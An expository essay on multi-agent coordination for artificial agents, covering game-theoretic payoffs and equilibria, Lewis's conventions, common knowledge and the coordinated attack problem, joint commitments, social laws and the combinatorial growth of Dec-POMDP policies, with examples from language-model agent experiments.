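# Designing Artificial Agents to Coordinate: Requirements, Difficulties and Principles of Rational Choice

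## What coordination means and how it is described

Multi-agent coordination is the problem of getting several artificial agents to choose actions that fit together. An agent here is a program or robot that decides for itself what to do, based on what it observes. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem through search and rescue, warehouse logistics, transport, satellite systems and groups of language models. Part of the problem is ordinary engineering, such as settling which agent sends which message to which. Another part is the philosophical question of what principle an agent should follow when the result of its choice depends on what other agents choose. The standard answer in game theory is that each agent should maximise its own payoff, and engineers have often applied this answer to machines that ought to work together.

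In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes a project from early 2026 in which sixteen copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The agents shared one code repository, and no agent directed the others. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file into a common folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the later one to pick another. This worked well while the compiler had hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It failed when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, which amounted to a single giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini himself fixed this with a new test program that compiled a random selection of most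 of the kernel's files with an established compiler and the rest with the agents' compiler, so that different agents ran into different bugs.

The sixteen agents' interests did not conflict in this episode, since all had the same assignment and none stood to gain from another's failure. They got in one another's way because what was useful for each to do depended on what the other fifteen were doing. Agents that care about the group's result still have the separate problem of matching their actions to one another's.

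### Payoffs, best replies and equilibria

Game theory describes such situations as games. Stirling's *Conditional Game Theory* defines a game as a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent, by that agent's own standards. The group payoff measures how good the outcome is for all the agents together, and the simplest way to calculate it is to add up the individual payoffs.

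Suppose two coding agents each choose one of two bugs to fix. Each agent gets a payoff of 1 if it works on a bug alone and 0 if both choose the same bug. An agent's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If one agent takes bug 1, the other's best reply is bug 2. Often an agent can only guess what the others will do, so it compares expected payoffs, which weight each possible payoff by its probability. If an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will take bug 1, its expected payoff is 0.7 from bug 2 and 0.3 from bug 1.

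A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. When the first agent plays x and the second plays y, their payoffs are u₁(x, y) and u₂(x, y). The pair (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium if u₁(x\*, y\*) ≥ u₁(x, y\*) for every x open to the first agent, and u₂(x\*, y\*) ≥ u₂(x\*, y) for every y open to the second. The two coding agents have two equilibria, one for each way of dividing the bugs. It is not an equilibrium for both to work on bug 1, because either would gain by switching. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but its outcome is not necessarily good.

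Individual rationality is the principle that an agent should choose whatever maximises its own expected payoff, given what it expects the others to do.

### Coordination and its neighbours

In *Commitments and conventions* (1993), Nick Jennings defined coordination as the process in which an agent reasons about its own possible actions and the actions it anticipates from others, to try to make the whole community act coherently. Later work still uses this definition. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination more broadly as "managing dependencies between activities", so activities that don't depend on each other need no coordination. It also pairs common dependencies with ways of handling them. Activities that share a resource can use it first come, first served, as with Carlini's text files, or bid for it. An activity that needs another's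 output can wait for a notification, and activities that must happen together need a schedule.

Dependencies between agents' goals differ in strength and direction. In *Coordination Techniques for Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, Jennings calls a dependency strong if the dependent goal fails unless the dependency is met, as when one agent is the only source of a figure that another needs, and weak if it only helps or hinders the goal. A dependency can also run one way, as with that figure, or both ways, as when two agents must act at the same moment. Agents with a strong two-way dependency of this kind have to agree on a time, whereas with a weak one-way dependency it may be enough for one agent to pass on a useful result when it has one.

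The two definitions differ on whether central control counts as coordination. In a centralised system, as Sun and colleagues describe it, every agent reports to a control centre, which decides which agents deal with which. Malone and Crowston list a manager's decision among their coordination processes, so by their definition this is coordination. By Jennings's definition, only the controller coordinates, because the agents under it need not consider one another. Jennings also doubts that a controller is practical in most real applications, because reports of every action would overload the communication channel and the failure of one machine would disable the rest. A plan fixed in advance is a similar case. If two trains never collide because they follow a good timetable, the planner did the coordinating. Stirling and Tummolini, in *Conditional Game Theory as a Model for Coordinated Decision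 Making*, call this kind of coordination built-in, since each participant performs a part assigned beforehand, and contrast it with emergent coordination, where participants respond to one another as they go. The discussion below concerns agents that choose their actions in light of one another's, so that the actions fit together.

Cooperation differs from coordination, and Malone and Crowston note that the word usually implies shared goals. A stricter definition is more useful here, in which an agent cooperates when it acts for a joint benefit although it could gain by not doing so. Two robots coordinate when they pick different doors to avoid a collision, but they do not cooperate in this sense because neither gives anything up. A program cooperates without coordinating if it shares its computing time with any agent that asks, to its own disadvantage and whatever it gets in return. Opponents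 can also coordinate to some degree. Stirling and Tummolini give the example of tennis players, who oppose each other in a systematic way.

Outward behaviour can also depend on luck, and Jennings argues that an observer who sees only that behaviour cannot in general tell whether agents have coordinated. In one case, borrowed from the philosopher John Searle, people sitting in a park run to the same tree when it starts to rain, because it is the only shelter. A dance company whose choreography ends at that tree could make identical movements, but only the dancers would be coordinating. In the second case, a robot does its best to keep out of another robot's way but fails. It sees the other robot heading for exit 2, concludes that the other will leave that way, and so chooses exit 1. The other robot was only fetching something near exit 2 and also means to leave by exit 1, so they block the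 doorway.

To sort these cases, we can ask whether the agent would have acted differently if it had expected the others to act differently. The people in the park would have run to the tree regardless. A dancer who expected the rest of the company to stay put would have had no reason to run. The first robot would have taken exit 2 if it had expected the second at exit 1, so it was coordinating, but on bad information. Passing this test is not quite enough, since a saboteur who waits to see what the others build before breaking it also passes. The agent must also adjust so that the actions fit together. But the test does not require goodwill. In *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby (2008) suggest that an agent with no interest in others could coordinate only by accident. This seems too strong, because a robot can avoid a collision purely to prevent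 damage to itself.

Experimenters can run something close to this test on machines. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave each agent in a pair of language-model agents half of a calculation. In one run, the first agent had to add the digits of 861298 (34) and the second those of 659838 (39), and the right answer for both was the product, 1326. Neither agent had the other's number, and no prompt mentioned that other agents existed. Each prompt described a storage space attached to the agent's own workspace, which the two agents in fact shared. Many of the models tested stored their own half there, looked again later, and found the missing half. In two independently built versions of the experiment, both agents succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and 47 of 50 runs, but in none after the researchers made the storage private without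 changing the interface.

Counting how often one agent read another's entry would have been a poor guide to whether it relied on that entry. In the same run, an agent with an unrelated task read a stored 77 that a different agent had written, judged it incorrect, and submitted its own answer of 52. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) defines a stricter test for learning agents, in which an agent shows "positive listening" if at least one message would change its behaviour, compared with receiving no message. This is the counterfactual question applied to messages instead of expectations. The private-storage result establishes that success depended on what the partner had written, but not whether either agent expected anything of a partner. It is therefore better evidence that the agents managed a dependency than that they reasoned about others in Jennings's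 sense.

Coordination is distinct from skill at the task itself. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) scores teams of language models separately on the base task and on coordination, and progress on the base task did not reliably come with progress on coordination. Two of the models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, scored higher on coordination than on the base task.

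### Three reference games

Three small games illustrate the difficulties separately. In each, two agents choose simultaneously and without communicating. The rows are the first agent's actions and the columns are the second's. Each cell gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

The matching game, which game theorists call Hi-Lo, has no conflict of interest in it.

| Matching game | High | Low |
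|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two payoffs are equal in every cell, so whatever is better for one agent is better for the other, and the only problem left is matching. Replacing each agent's own payoff with the group payoff would only double the numbers. The best reply to High is High and the best reply to Low is Low. If an agent thinks the other will choose High with probability p, it expects 2p from High and 1 − p from Low, so High is better whenever p is above one third. Both-High and both-Low are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks High with probability one third and averages only two thirds. Individual rationality therefore tells an agent what to do once it has an expectation about the other, but the other agent needs an expectation about the first in the same way. *Coordination* (2016), a chapter of the book *Theory of Social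 Choice on Networks*, calls it "an uncomfortable fact" that game theory has no definitive way to choose among the equilibria. To most people High looks like the obvious choice, so the game is a good test of whether a principle of choice is complete enough to recommend it.

The dilemma game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and here the agents' interests do conflict.

| Dilemma game | Cooperate | Defect |
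|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −3, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, −3 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives the first agent 4 rather than 3 if the second cooperates, and 1 rather than −3 if the second defects, so defecting is its best reply either way. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the second agent. Two individually rational agents therefore both defect, which is the only equilibrium, and get 1 each. Their group payoff is 2, where mutual cooperation would have given 6. Better information about the other agent would not help, since an individually rational agent defects whatever it expects the other to do. Such an agent fails the counterfactual test in this game, though it passes in the matching game.

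In the two-task game, task A is worth 10 and task B is worth 4, and agents who choose the same task split its value.

| Two-task game | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| **Task A** | 5, 5 | 10, 4 |
| **Task B** | 4, 10 | 2, 2 |

If the other agent chooses A, an agent gets 5 by choosing A and 4 by choosing B. If the other agent chooses B, the agent gets 10 by choosing A and 2 by choosing B. A is the better choice whatever the other agent does, so both choose A, task B goes undone, and the group payoff is 10. If one agent had chosen B instead, it would have lost 1 and the other would have gained 5, raising the group payoff to 14.

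This game differs from the other two in that the best joint result requires the agents to choose different tasks. Self-interest is only part of the difficulty. Even if both agents aim for the highest group payoff, each does best to take whichever task the other leaves, and nothing in the table determines which of them should take B. If each assumes that the other will take A, both choose B and their total is 4, which is worse than the selfish outcome.

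Larger groups face the same difficulty. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten language-model agents guess whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses, did not know how many they were, and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total jumps by 50 and overshoots. They then all lower their guesses together, and the total oscillates. The group succeeds only if its members' strategies complement one another. When Riedl gave each agent a distinct persona and told it to think about what the others might do, the agents settled into stable differences that served the shared target. Groups given only the plain instructions showed little such alignment.

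### Using a model to explain and using a model to build

Stirling distinguishes two uses of the same payoff table. Social scientists use game theory for analysis, with a model that approximates existing behaviour and helps to explain or predict it. Engineers use it for synthesis, to build new agents. Their models "do dictate behavior", Stirling writes, because the agent will carry out whatever principle of choice its designer gives it.

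A poor principle of choice is an error of description when an economist uses it to predict what people will do, but a design fault when an engineer builds it into a machine. Suppose an economist uses the two-task game to predict how two couriers will divide a large district and a small one. The model predicts that both will choose the large district, but the couriers know each other and split the work. The economist revises the model, and the parcels are still delivered. Now suppose an engineer programs two delivery robots to choose best replies to the same payoffs. Both robots go to the large district every morning, and nobody in the small one gets a parcel. Observing the robots will never refute the model, because they do exactly what it prescribes.

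Engineers can set their agents' incentives in a way that economists cannot. Malone and Crowston point out that a programmer usually has complete control over the incentives of a program module, whereas human motives are complex and hard to make out. The engineer could therefore keep the robots selfish and change their payoffs, though whether that would be enough is a large, separate question.

Designers also have less complete control over their agents than they did in 1994. Carlini wrote no payoff table or decision rule for the sixteen agents, and left each to work out what to do next. They mostly took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, which is also a principle of choice, though no one designed it. It does little harm when there are hundreds of failing tests and a lock on each. But sixteen copies of one model are likely to pick the same problem, and on the Linux kernel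 they all went after the same bug.

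## What a group needs before it can coordinate

Carlini's sixteen agents shared a goal and had the skill to fix the kernel bug, but they still got in one another's way. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed that such a group may lack matching expectations, common knowledge, commitments its members can rely on, or rules fixed in advance. Most of these are necessary only for particular kinds of coordination, and a designer can often supply one in place of another.

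### Matching expectations

An agent that chooses best replies must form expectations about the other agents before it can choose. Expectations match when each agent expects the others to do what they will do, confidently enough that doing its own part is its best reply. Matching expectations are enough to produce a match, but not necessarily the best one. In the matching game, if one agent firmly expects High and the other firmly expects Low, they get nothing. If both firmly expect Low, both are right, but each gets 1 when it could have had 2.

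It is harder to explain where the expectations come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) analyses a case from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which a couple lose each other in a department store. Suppose the couple, Robert and Liz, would be equally happy to meet on any of the store's four floors, so the payoffs don't favour one floor over another. Robert should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there. She will go there only if she expects him to, so he needs an expectation about her expectation, then one about her expectation of his, and so on without end.

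Agents coordinate badly if they reason from the payoffs alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes the most ambitious attempt to solve coordination problems this way, a theory by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Under this theory, two people who must choose between two equally good restaurants pick at random, so they meet only half the time. People do better in practice. Schelling asked subjects when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York on a given day if they could not communicate beforehand, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. An option that stands out like this is called a focal point.

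The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that noticing a focal point doesn't give anyone a reason to choose it, because we can't assume that others will choose it too. Her objection seems right as a point about pure rationality. Focal points work for psychological reasons, because the same things strike people as obvious and people count on this. A designer can't assume that this is true of machines. Agents can also form matching expectations without focal points if they have talked beforehand or met the same problem before.

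David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) deals with problems that recur. On Lewis's definition, a regularity R in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if the following five clauses are true and are common knowledge in the group:

1. All the members follow R.
2. Each member expects the others to follow it.
3. The members rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
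4. Each member wants all of them to follow R, provided that no more than one fails to.
5. There is another possible regularity, incompatible with R, that each member would want all of them to follow, again provided that no more than one failed to.

In a warehouse where robots are meant to keep to the right of the aisles, the first clause requires that they actually do so, not just that they have agreed to. In a later reply to a critic, Lewis cites the Third Hague Convention of 1907, an agreement not to wage undeclared war. Most later wars between the parties were undeclared, so there was no convention in Lewis's sense. Under the second clause, each robot expects the others to keep right. This gives it a reason to do the same, because a robot that expected oncoming traffic on the right would do better on the left. The third clause excludes serious conflicts of interest. Under the fourth, if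 all but one robot keep right, every robot wants the last one to do so too, whether that is itself or another. The fifth makes the regularity arbitrary, since keeping left would have worked as well. Eating and sleeping are regularities but not conventions because people have no such alternative.

In the matching game, both-High and both-Low can each be a convention, because each agent wants to match the other and the definition does not require the better outcome. The dilemma game has no convention when agents play it once. Mutual cooperation fails the fourth clause because each agent would rather defect if the other cooperates, and mutual defection fails it because an agent that defects would rather the other cooperated. Lewis's conventions therefore solve the problem of matching, but not the problem of caring about the group's result.

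Critics have attacked nearly every clause of Lewis's definition. Gilbert challenges the first with the example of a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes, though few people still send them. Lewis did later allow occasional exceptions. Against the fourth, the economist Robert Sugden points to conventions of property. If people fight for items they already hold and give way otherwise, the rule sustains itself, even though each person who follows it is glad when others don't fight for what they hold. Tyler Burge argues that people need not know of any alternative to their convention, as in an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language. A designer can accept all these criticisms and still keep the idea that matters most for building agents, that each agent conforms because it expects the others to.

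Conventions can also arise with very little reasoning. Brian Skyrms used a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. In certain games where one player signals and another responds, the population almost always settles on a shared code, and chance decides which one. Sugden replies that agents who learn from the past must already agree on how to extend a pattern. If a partner has chosen the same action a hundred times, "always this action" and "this action until today" fit the record equally well. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* gives a more realistic example, in which two drivers approach a junction. Depending on the place, the driver who goes first is the one who would arrive first, the one on the more important road, or the one coming from the right. If a newcomer sees a car go first when it is both on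 the main road and coming from the right, they cannot tell which of the last two rules applies. Agents trained separately may generalise from the same crossings in different ways.

### Common knowledge

Lewis required a convention to be common knowledge. Binmore (2008) doubts this requirement in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, because on the standard formal account it is almost impossible for anything to become common knowledge in a large society.

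*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines common knowledge in steps. Eφ means that everyone in the group knows φ. E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and Eᵏφ repeats "everyone knows that" k times. Common knowledge of φ, written Cφ, means that Eᵏφ holds for every k.

The steps can make a practical difference. Suppose that two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. But for all Alice knows, she is clean and Bob sees no mud, so she does not know that he knows. Their father then announces that at least one of them is muddy. Both already knew this, but now each also knows that the other knows. When he asks whether either can prove that they are muddy, both say no. Alice can then infer that she is muddy, because Bob would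 have said yes if he had seen a clean forehead. Bob can reason in the same way. This reasoning requires E², and the children had only E before their father spoke.

In the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978, no finite number of steps is enough. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The two generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may be lost or captured.

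General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so A will not attack. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. Now A knows that B received the plan, but B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and realises that A will not attack without it. So B needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement, but if A sends one, A will not know whether it arrived. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but the sender of the latest message never knows whether it arrived.

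No cleverer scheme would work either. Suppose one did, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it could work. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must attack together, the receiver has to attack even if the message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and the scheme would have worked with one fewer, which contradicts the assumption. The number cannot be zero either, because then B would never have heard of a plan.

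Halpern and Moses proved more generally that if messages may always fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge that would not have become common knowledge without messages. They also proved that generals who follow a correct protocol must have common knowledge of the attack when they attack. So if a protocol ensures that neither general attacks alone, the generals never attack, even when every messenger gets through. In game-theoretic terms, according to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, nobody can design a mechanism that guarantees a coordinated attack.

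Even reliable messages don't create common knowledge if their delivery time is uncertain. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, consider a channel on which every message arrives within a short time ε, though nobody knows exactly when. After ε has passed, the sender knows that the receiver has the message. The receiver can't tell when it was sent, so he needs longer to be sure that the sender knows this, and every further round of "she knows that he knows" takes another ε. They never reach common knowledge, however small ε is, because it would have to begin for both at the same instant, and the uncertainty about timing prevents that. If they share a clock and the message includes its sending time, m, it becomes common knowledge at m + ε that the message was sent.

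Real systems lack perfectly synchronised clocks and perfectly predictable messages, so strictly speaking they cannot create common knowledge. Halpern and Moses explain that they still coordinate because few tasks require agents to act at exactly the same instant. Weaker kinds of knowledge are enough when the timing can be less exact.

| Kind of knowledge | When everyone comes to know | What the agents can guarantee |
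|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | At the same instant | Acting simultaneously |
| ε-common knowledge | Within a period of length ε | Acting within ε of one another |
| Timestamped common knowledge | When each agent's own clock shows a set time | Acting at that reading of their own clocks |
| Eventual common knowledge | Sooner or later | All acting at some point |

These are attainable when messages are sure to arrive, although the ε version also needs a limit on delivery time. They do not help Gray's generals, whose messages may never arrive. Halpern and Moses show that no protocol can guarantee even that one general will eventually attack if the other does.

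The generals can still accept a small risk that one attacks alone. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch devised a randomised protocol for this, which Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, recast in terms of knowledge. The generals exchange messages for R rounds. One of them secretly draws a number between 1 and R at the start and includes it in every message. Each general tracks a level, which corresponds to how many layers of "everyone knows" have built up, and attacks if the final level reaches the secret number. Lost messages can leave the two levels at most one apart. The generals then disagree only if the secret number equals the higher level, which has a probability of 1/R. With a hundred rounds, the risk is at most 1%. If both favour attacking and every message arrives, they are certain to attack. Varghese and Lynch had shown that no protocol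 could get the risk below 1/(R + 1), and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that 1/R is the best possible.

More communication is not always better, as Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game shows. Lizzi and Joanna want to eat where their favourite chef is working. The chef is usually at branch A of a restaurant but sometimes at branch B, and only Lizzi knows which. When the chef is at B, they get 2 each if both go there, but anyone who goes to B alone loses 4, and going to A yields nothing. Going to B is therefore worth the risk only if the probability that the other will be there is above two thirds. When the chef is at B, Lizzi e-mails Joanna, and their computers automatically confirm every message and every confirmation until one gets lost.

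Suppose Lizzi sends her message and gets no confirmation. Either her message was lost or the reply was, and the first is slightly more likely, because a reply can be lost only if the message arrived. If her message was lost, Joanna knows nothing and goes to A. So Lizzi puts the chance of finding Joanna at B below one half, and goes to A herself. Now suppose Joanna receives the message, confirms it, and hears nothing more. By the same reasoning, it is more likely than not that Lizzi never got the confirmation, in which case Lizzi goes to A, and so Joanna does too. The same argument applies however many messages they exchange, so perfectly rational diners go to A even after seventeen confirmations.

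A designer could switch off the confirmations. If Lizzi sends a single message and goes to B, and Joanna goes to B whenever she receives one, each is playing a best reply as long as fewer than a third of messages are lost. If 1% are lost, they dine together on 99% of the evenings when the chef is at B. The confirmations are harmful because they give Lizzi a reason to change her mind. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson found that if sending or reading messages reduces the players' payoffs, either long exchanges do not occur or the players stop attending to them.

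Harvey Lederman takes the paradox as evidence against its assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. If one player thinks it likely enough that the other will go to B regardless, they can meet there after a few messages. Agents need common knowledge to guarantee that they act simultaneously, but they need only enough confidence in each other to make it likely. In the matching game, confidence of a little over one third is enough.

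### Commitments and the rules for dropping them

The games so far end as soon as both agents have chosen. Most joint work takes longer, and the agents have to rely on one another in the meantime. Jennings argues that all coordination rests on commitments and conventions. He defines a commitment as a pledge to follow a course of action, and a convention as an agent's policy for deciding when to reconsider a commitment and what to do then. "Monitoring rule" is a clearer name for this policy, because Lewis uses "convention" to mean something else.

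Commitments matter most when a goal has several parts that must all succeed. If two robots must lift opposite ends of a beam, each has reason to start only if it believes the other will do its part. A robot that dropped its commitments whenever it had a new idea would be useless as a partner, but one that never dropped them would keep lifting after the beam had broken. In experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff, "bold" agents, which never reconsidered, did better than those that reconsidered often. Jennings adds that more sophisticated monitoring rules become much more valuable when the surroundings change fast.

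Under a widely used rule from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 model of individual agents, an agent keeps its commitment until it believes that the goal has been achieved, that the goal is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer holds. This is sensible for an agent on its own, but it can split up a team. Suppose three self-driving trucks are travelling in convoy to a depot, and the second picks up a radio report that the depot has closed. It concludes that the goal is impossible and turns off. Each truck obeys the rule given what it knows, but the first drives on to a locked gate while the third follows the second wherever it goes.

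Cohen and Levesque's paper *Teamwork* (1991) fills this gap with the idea of a joint intention. Members of a team with a joint intention mutually believe that they all have the goal. Mutual belief has the same endless structure as common knowledge, but it may be mistaken. The members may give up the goal together once they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or pointless. A member who privately discovers that the goal is any of these may stop working towards it, but must then try to make the discovery mutually believed. The second truck therefore has to tell the other two that the depot has closed before it drops the matter.

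Jennings turns this into a minimum rule for joint action. A member must tell all the others if its commitment to the goal changes, or if it still wants the goal but intends to pursue it separately, like a truck that decides to take its own route to the depot. When the others learn that a commitment has lapsed, they must work out whether the joint action is still viable. For goals that are linked but not shared, Jennings suggests a rule that requires less communication. An agent that abandons its goal always tells those who cannot succeed without it, but tells those it merely helps only if the communication channel has spare capacity.

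The duty to inform is in tension with the coordinated attack result. If the trucks' radios are unreliable, the second truck can never be certain that all three mutually believe the depot is closed, so an agent that took the duty literally would send acknowledgements for ever. Jennings's version is easier to satisfy because it requires only that the agent inform the others. A designer could have the trucks treat the closure as settled after one acknowledgement from each. Some trucks might then treat it as settled slightly before others do, just as the sites of a database can briefly differ while they record a new transaction. Halpern and Moses call that interval a "window of vulnerability".

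The SharedPlans theory of Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus, set out in the 1990s, adds an account of the plan itself. The members of a group with a SharedPlan mutually believe that they intend to act together, and they agree on a recipe, meaning a set of steps, though they may fill in parts of it later. An agent or subgroup takes on each step. Each member intends to do its own steps and also intends that the others succeed in theirs. If the third truck gets a puncture, the goal is still possible and nobody has dropped a commitment, but the other two have a reason to wait or bring a spare wheel because they intend that the third truck complete its part. If the trucks' larger goal was to get food to a town, the closed depot means that only one step of the recipe has failed, and the group can look for another place to unload.

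How much of this is necessary depends on what the agents can see and how much they need one another. If the depot's closure were visible from the road, the trucks wouldn't need a duty to report it. The duty is essential when one member learns something that the others need to know but can't observe. Jennings's larger claim, that all coordination can be reduced to commitments and rules for monitoring them, is harder to accept. Jennings shows that organisational roles, exchanges of plans and joint planning can all be described in this way. But two agents who both choose High in the matching game have made no commitment, and neither has the robot that picks the exit it expects to be free. We could call any predictable action a commitment, but then the claim would apply to almost everything and be of little use to a designer.

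A commitment also helps only if the agent keeps it. Two agents in the dilemma game could pledge to cooperate, but an agent that maximises its own payoff would break the pledge and collect 4. Jennings assumes that agents try to honour their pledges unless circumstances change, so the designer has to build in that disposition.

### Rules fixed in advance

Agents have less to work out if their designers have already restricted what they may do. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No programmer could foresee every encounter, and robots that negotiated each one would do little else. They proposed social laws, which are rules that every programmer follows and can assume the others follow. For example, if all the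 robots keep to the right of a path, they will never meet head-on, so they don't need to negotiate or have a traffic controller.

Formally, a social law is a set of constraints, each of which forbids an action in any state where a given condition is true. A good law must let an agent get from any important state to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. It therefore has to be strict enough to keep agents from colliding or blocking one another, but loose enough to allow useful movement. Finding such a law automatically can take an enormous amount of computation.

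Shoham and Tennenholtz design traffic laws for robots on an n-by-n grid, where two robots collide if they are in the same cell. Their first law is for robots that cannot sense one another. Every robot must keep moving, one cell at a time, along a single loop that passes through every cell. All the robots move at the same speed and in the same direction, so they never collide, and each eventually reaches every cell. But on a 100-by-100 grid the loop has 10,000 cells, so a robot whose destination is the cell just behind it must make 9,999 moves to get there.

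The second law requires robots that can detect others one cell away. It places a coarser network of one-way lanes over the grid, with neighbouring lanes running in opposite directions, and the robot that reaches a junction first has priority. Further rules govern movement inside the blocks between the lanes. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a journey that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n. A journey of n steps can thus take about three times as long as on an empty grid, but this is still far shorter than a tour of the whole grid. Robots can still choose their destinations and the order in which they visit them.

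Some social laws, such as keeping right, are conventions in Lewis's sense, but others are not. In the matching game, a law that forbids Low leads both agents to choose High, and neither would gain by breaking it. In the two-task game, a law that forbids task A to the agent with the higher serial number would secure the higher group payoff, but that agent would gain by disobeying. Under a law against defecting in the dilemma game, each agent would gain by disobeying. Shoham and Tennenholtz's guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys. If a law requires an agent to give something up, its programmer needs a reason to obey other than that agent's payoff.

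### The objection from simple agents

*Who's afraid of common knowledge?* cites Skyrms to point out that ants and bacteria coordinate without reasoning about what anyone knows or expects. The robots under the first traffic law do not detect one another. It may therefore seem wrong to call expectations, common knowledge or commitments requirements of coordination.

A good reply in the robots' case is that the designer has met the requirements for them. Shoham and Tennenholtz knew where every robot would go, and chose one pattern for all of them. The robots are fully committed to the loop because their programs contain no other option. They even have common knowledge of the law under Halpern and Moses's definitions, by which a processor knows whatever is true in every situation compatible with its own internal state, whether or not it can reason about it. Anything that holds in every possible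 run of the system is therefore common knowledge from the start. Halpern and Moses mention that a group can have common knowledge without exchanging messages, for example through information that a designer has "inserted into" the processors before they join a system. Gray's generals could have attacked together at dawn if they had agreed to do so before taking up their positions.

This kind of knowledge is easy to acquire, and it would be misleading to credit the robots with much because they have it. They fail the counterfactual test, because each would follow the loop whatever it expected of the others. Their actions fit together because somebody else coordinated them, as with trains that follow a good timetable. Ants had no designer, but natural selection may have had a similar effect by removing patterns of behaviour that fitted together badly, as it does in Skyrms's models.

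The arrangement also works only in situations the designer foresaw. If a robot breaks down on the loop, the robot behind will drive into it, because the robots have no sensors and their law does not allow for stopping. To prevent this, the designer has to either add a rule for breakdowns in advance or give the robots some way to notice that another has stopped and to warn the rest.

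## Why coordinated behaviour is hard to build in

A designer might try to prepare for breakdowns and every other event by working out in advance what each robot should do after anything it might observe. This is hard even if all the robots have exactly the same goal. The number of possible plans grows so fast that finding the best one may take an impossible amount of computation. And if different people design the robots, each designer may find an excellent plan that doesn't fit the others' plans.

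### Searching for the best joint policy

The standard model of this planning problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its own actions, and "partially observable" that the agents may not see everything relevant. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state of the world and the actions taken in it. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define the model for two agents by these parts:

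- S, a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state
- A₁ and A₂, the actions open to each agent
- P(s, a₁, a₂, s′), the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂
- R(s, a₁, a₂, s′), the payoff from that move, which belongs to both agents jointly
- Ω₁ and Ω₂, the observations each agent can make
- O(s, a₁, a₂, s′, o₁, o₂), the probability that the agents then observe o₁ and o₂
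- T, the number of steps

Suppose two robots have to push a heavy box across a warehouse, and each sees only whether the floor at its own end is clear or blocked. At every step, each robot either pushes or waits. A policy specifies what a robot does after every possible sequence of its own observations. A joint policy consists of one policy for each robot, and the designer wants the joint policy with the highest expected total payoff over T steps.

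Over four steps, each robot takes its first action before observing anything. It has one of two possible observation histories by its second action, one of four by its third and one of eight by its fourth. A policy specifies one of two actions for each of these 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 situations, so each robot has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 policies. Two robots therefore have 2³⁰ possible pairs of policies, just over a billion. A fifth step raises the number of pairs to 2⁶², more than four billion billion. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) gives a general formula. With |A| actions, |Ω| observations and T steps, each agent has |A|^((|Ω|^T − 1)/(|Ω| − 1)) policies, and the number of joint policies for N agents is that number raised to the power N.

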